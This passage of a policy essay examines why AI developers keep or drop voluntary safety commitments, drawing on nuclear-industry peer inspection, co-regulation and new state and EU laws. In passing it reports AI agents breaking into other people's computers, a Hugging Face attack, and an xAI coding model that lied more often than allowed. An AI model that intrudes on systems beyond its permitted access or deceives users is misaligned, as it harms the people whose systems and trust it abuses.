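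Competition and the threat of law are linked causes. A company that expects a law to bind its rivals next year may accept an extra cost until then. If no law is coming, it has to bear that cost alone indefinitely. Kaplan's complaint about acting alone would have been weaker if Congress had been about to impose the same duty on everyone. So the reduced threat of federal law may have contributed to Anthropic's decision even if the people who made it thought only about competitors.

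### How much the federal threat explains

The simplest version of the theory predicts that commitments will weaken after January 2025 and recover only when a federal law becomes more likely. Commitments did weaken, but the pauses and the shelved release count against the prediction about recovery, because the companies acted before the election and against the president's stated wishes.

A defender of the theory could answer that companies look ahead, since in Glachant's model a firm's compliance depends on the threat it expects later. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and executives could see that the next Congress might be less friendly. According to Axios, the FTC's inquiry had also begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the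 Hugging Face attack. Companies may therefore have perceived a growing threat all summer.

This answer is possible, but it is circular without separate evidence of what executives expected in August 2026, before the election result was known.

OpenAI's request for regulation also fits the theory poorly, since a company that behaves well to avoid a law would not normally ask for one. It might ask because it prefers a single national law to many state laws, and the House bills would have offered that exchange. The accord is closer to what the theory predicts, because it let six companies show that they were acting and choose their own auditors. But they signed it with a president who was not threatening them with a law, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

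Whether companies meet the new deadlines also will not show if they are responding to political pressure, because the deadlines fall just before and just after the new Congress meets. A company that has hired an auditor by then could be preparing for a hostile committee or simply doing what it agreed to do in September.

### States, Europe, staff and investors

If state and European laws were the reason companies kept their commitments, the companies should have kept those the laws required and dropped the rest. This fits the period before the summer of 2026 well. Developers in California and Europe had legal reasons to keep publishing frameworks, and none of the leading companies stopped. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which no law obliged it to keep. The thin document that Anthropic wrote for California also fits, because it shows that the company paid close attention to the law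 and to how little it required.

The state laws are a less convincing explanation for the pauses. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue, given Gallagher's figure of almost $20 billion a year. The laws better explain the companies' promise of outside auditing. A few months before they made that promise in the accord, Illinois approved a bill that makes such auditing compulsory, so they may have volunteered for something they expected to have to do anyway. They may equally have been responding to the summer's break-ins.

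Investors could push a company toward or away from caution. Hermle and Leicht thought that investors who fund training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns, which would add to the pressure of competition. But investors may also worry about a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers. Employees can press for caution by threatening to leave, and a developer that depends on a few hundred specialists has reason to listen. Most of that pressure is private, though, so outsiders cannot tell from a resignation in September what managers were hearing in July.

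## What keeps commitments in place when the threat is weak

Pressure from staff and investors may keep an AI developer careful, but outsiders can't rely on it because they don't see it. American nuclear power companies organised such pressure among themselves, in what is perhaps the best-documented success of self-regulation. Other arrangements use laws, auditors or customers to hold companies to their promises. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union are now trying some of these on AI developers.

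### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By December the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), traced this change to a sense of shared fate. One person told him that at Three Mile Island, "One plant ruined it for everybody." Companies that had acted independently now believed that an accident at any plant could close them all.

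This left them with an assurance problem like the ferry companies'. INPO addresses it by inspecting every plant. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that, as of 2010, teams of about 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Some team members were permanent staff and others were on loan from companies other than the one being inspected. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant.

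INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged the best plants less. The insurer required each company to belong to INPO or prove that it had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever left INPO. An association normally struggles to punish a member that can resign, but a nuclear company that resigned would have risked losing its insurance.

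The oil spill commission thought INPO had helped to make plants safer. Since the 1980s the industry had significantly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns and cut its rate of collective radiation accidents by a factor of six. These figures do not separate INPO's influence from that of other changes after Three Mile Island, including stricter government oversight. Owners also have a commercial reason to run their reactors well, because they lose revenue when one shuts down unexpectedly.

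The system also failed badly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that severe corrosion had left only a thin layer of metal holding back the reactor's cooling water. Lochbaum (2017) writes that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. INPO had been inspecting plants for about two decades by then. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

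### A permanent threat

INPO can work when no legislature is considering a law, but it still operates under a regulatory threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, inspects every plant and can shut one down. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors, held meetings and wrote letters, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had not fixed the plant in more than two years, but it helped remove the management once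 the regulator had acted.

INPO's record therefore looks like evidence that self-regulation can work when the threat is permanent. The regulator can use existing law against a single company, so a firm that neglects its plant can't count on the rest of the industry to protect it, and the threat remains when politicians turn to other issues.

The threat is only part of the explanation. Federal regulators could deny or withdraw licences before 1979, yet the companies didn't police each other. Some insiders also doubted that the NRC would use its powers. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the campaign group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If he was right, INPO did some of its best work while the regulator was reluctant to act. But the NRC did use its powers in 1987, when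 it shut Peach Bottom.

A better test may be under way. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* summarises a February 2026 roundtable where participants discussed a year of developments that had challenged the NRC's independence. If the agency weakens and the plants stay as safe, the case for shared fate, peer pressure and insurance will be much stronger. But INPO keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders might learn of a decline only from an accident.

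Electricity companies handled coal ash differently. When political opposition blocked state and federal rules on the toxic ash, power companies adopted a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam holding ash in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons. The oil spill commission cites this as a warning against self-policing without government. One spill is weak evidence of how companies managed ash elsewhere, but the industry that accepted INPO's inspections evidently did not manage every hazard as carefully.

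### Government standards behind an industry code

Gunningham thought very few industries could copy INPO, because an industry would need a small number of firms, a strong sense of shared fate, and a private interest in safety that largely matched the public's. He proposed co-regulation for the chemical industry and described in some detail how it would work.

Government would set minimum standards for environmental results, and every company would have to meet them, whether or not it had joined Responsible Care. The industry's codes would describe one way to meet them. A company could use another method, but if challenged it would have to prove that method was as good. Members would check their own compliance and hire outside auditors, while officials would review the results and keep the power to prosecute. Companies outside the programme would face standards at least as tough, so they would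 gain nothing by staying out.

Gunningham also wanted the government to stop inspecting members regularly, so that its inspectors could concentrate on non-members. Audits, public information and complaints from neighbours would replace the regular inspections. Short and Toffel later found that facilities kept their commitments better where regulators watched them closely, which counts against ending regular inspections.

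He based his scheme partly on "enforced self-regulation", which the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 1982. Under Braithwaite's proposal, each company writes safety rules to suit its circumstances and submits them to a regulator, which approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. Citizens' groups can comment on the draft. The company then employs its own inspectors, and the government's inspectors check that these are independent and tough. Because the regulator has approved the rules, breaking them is an offence.

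Braithwaite and the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres added a theory of punishment in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to a warning, a fine, a prosecution and finally the loss of the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most dealings stay near the base because both sides know that the regulator can impose harsher sanctions.

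The pyramid's intermediate steps are important because a regulator whose only penalty is closing the company will rarely use it. Responsible Care had almost nothing between persuasion and expulsion, which may be one reason it expelled nobody. The pyramid fails if the regulator cannot detect violations or has grown too close to the industry to punish them. It also fails if a company's first serious violation causes a catastrophe, because tougher penalties for later violations come too late to prevent it.

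### Auditors, customers and insurers

An outside auditor can supply information that a regulator or a rival lacks. But third-party certification had no detectable effect on accidents at American chemical plants, so an audit does not guarantee better conduct. An audit's value depends heavily on who chooses the auditor. Gunningham found that Australia had few environmental auditors, that they had no professional accreditation, and that they depended heavily on private companies for work. An auditor who needs a client's business next year has reason to be lenient. INPO's inspectors also come from the industry, but they answer to companies that would all suffer if an inspector missed a problem.

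Customers can exert pressure too, as large chemical companies did on small ones. One producer said it hired "the carrier least likely to put our products into the Houston Ship Channel" rather than the cheapest one. This pressure works when the customer is more powerful than the supplier and would suffer from the supplier's mistakes. In AI, a few large developers sell to many smaller customers. A bank might refuse to buy a model that leaked its data, but it has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

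Insurers care about rare disasters, at least up to the amount they have agreed to pay. That amount can be low. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the whole pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft. Cybersecurity insurers have recently made their customers safer, mostly by insisting on well-known precautions such as prompt software updates. Insurers could probably do the same for careless AI developers, but they would find it hard to judge new dangers at the most advanced developers. A developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it also has little reason to worry about damages that exceed its assets.

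### Laws that wait for a missed target

A legislature can also pass a law that takes effect only if the industry misses a target. In Segerson and Wu's model of farm run-off, for example, a tax follows automatically if the water stays dirty. The threat then doesn't depend on ministers finding time and votes for a new bill years after the industry made its promise.

Switzerland used this approach for carbon dioxide. A law in force from 2000 allowed voluntary measures first and provided for a levy if they were not enough. The levy on heating fuels began in 2008 at 12 francs a tonne, and the rate later rose when emissions missed interim targets.

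An automatic trigger needs a target that everyone can measure. The European carmakers' promise of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre would have worked, but AI safety has no comparable measure. A legislature could attach a trigger to something easier to check, such as whether a company had hired an auditor by a certain date, but companies might meet the deadline and neglect whatever nobody was measuring. A later legislature could also repeal the trigger before it took effect.

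Thomas describes another proposal, which would make AI companies depend on one another's safety. Companies that joined a private governing body would receive protection from lawsuits, but all of them would lose it if one member's safety failure led the government to withdraw the body's certification. Each would therefore want the others to be careful, much as nuclear companies do. Thomas objects that the plan also allows specialised bodies with few members, where there would be little peer pressure.

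### American state laws

California was the first state to make AI developers' frameworks enforceable. The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

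The framework must explain the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. The company must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, but the law also allows lawsuits over breaches of the employee protections. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

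The law lets courts decide what a company's framework covers, which nobody outside the companies could do before. When xAI released a coding model in August 2025 that lied more often than the company's framework allowed, xAI alone decided that the limit did not cover coding models. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to take such a dispute to court. The argument over whether OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards arose in February 2026, so the law covered it.

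New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, shows that New York copied most of California's approach. But New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, requires them to register with the state, and sets a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

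Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the first American law to require an outside audit. From January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The act makes it a violation for a developer not to follow its own framework, with the same maximum penalties as in New York.

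These rules address some of the problems Gunningham saw in environmental auditing, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. There may also be few qualified auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins note that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* observes that the delay until 2028 gives people time to build the necessary expertise.

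Illinois also allows a company to follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's rules on reporting and audits. The standard can be nonbinding guidance, but once a company chooses it, breaking it violates Illinois law. A state could make a voluntary federal standard enforceable this way. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because the federal document must also set incident-reporting rules at least roughly as strict as the state's.

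California has meanwhile passed two laws on who checks AI systems. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 in 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, with requirements for their expertise and independence, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their conduct, CIO Dive reports. These laws may make audits more trustworthy, but SB 813 does not require any developer to undergo one.

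### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to Gunningham's co-regulation. It has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework, report on their models to the European Commission and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators.

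When the code opened for signature in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. Gunningham wanted the same arrangement for chemical companies that departed from their industry's code.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or remove it from the European market. These powers form something like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, which the American states lack.

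| | What is enforceable | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer's own framework; reports on models and incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties; registration | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
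| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties; yearly outside audit | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Registration from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Standards for verifiers; developers take part voluntarily | State Government Operations Agency oversees the scheme | None for developers that stay out | From January 2027 |
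| EU AI Act | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks; the code is one way to comply | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at almost $20 billion a year. At that level, a European fine could reach nearly $600 million, about 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A rational company would take far more care over its European duties if it expected the Commission to use its powers. The Commission has had them only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of whether it will.

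### The incentive to promise less

A law that holds companies to their own frameworks may encourage them to publish weaker ones. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for four weeks and another promises "appropriate testing". The first breaks the law if it tests a new model for three weeks, while the second probably complies even if it tests for only one. The more careful company faces the penalty, and its lawyers will advise it to promise less next time.

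California's law leaves room for this. A company must describe how it approaches each of the ten matters, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for any of them, so the company chooses its own thresholds. It can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On that wording, a developer could lower a standard, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later.

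Braithwaite's scheme addressed this by letting the regulator reject a weak set of rules before they took effect. Neither California nor Illinois gives an official that power, so defenders of these laws have to rely on other protections.

A list of required contents is one thing that keeps commitments in place. A company can't avoid an awkward subject altogether, and even a vague answer gives critics something to question. Europe's code demands more. It names particular risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, so a company that follows the code can't gain an advantage by leaving them out.

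Audits help only to a limited extent, because a vague framework is easy to comply with. The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the developer's own framework, so a company that fears a bad report has another reason to keep its promises modest. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could embarrass a company that has written procedures but doesn't follow them.

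Public comparison may do more to keep commitments in place. When every large developer has to cover the same ten matters, researchers can compare the frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues did, and a company that has promised less than its rivals will stand out. The duty to publish and justify changes also makes weakened commitments easier to spot. But grades at an INPO meeting matter because the people attending can hurt a poor performer, whereas a low score from an academic may have no consequences for an AI developer.

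California's ban on misleading statements adds some protection. A company may not make a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, even outside its official framework. If it claimed in a voluntary policy to run strict tests but never ran them, the attorney general could have a case. However, the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and dropping a sincere promise later does not make it a false statement.

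There is little evidence so far, and the clearest case, Anthropic's thin compliance document for California, supports the objection. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause soon afterwards, but it did not weaken the rest of its voluntary policy to match that document. Legal duties may therefore lead companies to keep two sets of promises, a modest one for the courts and a more ambitious one that they can revise freely. If so, the law protects a minimum but not the promises that would be hardest to keep.

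A fairer test would use the same criteria to grade each company's legally binding framework from before and after January 2026. Falling scores would support the objection, but competition could also lower them, so researchers would have to check whether promises the law doesn't cover had weakened just as much.

### A common rule-maker for AI developers

If every developer had to follow the same rules, no company could gain by writing weaker ones for itself. Thomas proposes a self-regulatory body with legal powers to achieve this, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA, and a broker who doesn't belong can't trade. FINRA writes the detailed rules, inspects its members and can fine them or ban them for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve its rules and can change them.

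In Thomas's version, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every leading AI developer to join the body, which would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. The body could, for example, set a minimum testing period and suspend a model released too early. It could make minor changes to its rules immediately, though the agency could reverse them afterwards. The law would also protect members from antitrust suits when they agreed on safety standards. The risk of such suits has limited what voluntary associations can do.

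Thomas accepts that such a body could come to serve the industry it regulates. Finance has many cautionary examples, such as Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, which went undetected for years. An AI body might have only a dozen members, each easier to watch but also very powerful. Thomas's proposed safeguards are independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene. INPO's example is another reason for caution about using the Forum. The oil spill commission refused to recommend the American Petroleum Institute as the oil industry's safety body because it was also a lobbyist, and Gunningham wanted to take Responsible Care away from the chemical associations for the same reason.

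AI developers could copy some of INPO's methods without waiting for Congress. There are few enough developers for their chief executives to meet in one room, and the companies could lend each other inspectors and compare grades. They would still lack a regulator that could close a careless company and an insurer that would refuse to cover it. Thomas's plan would supply the regulator, but only if Congress passed it.
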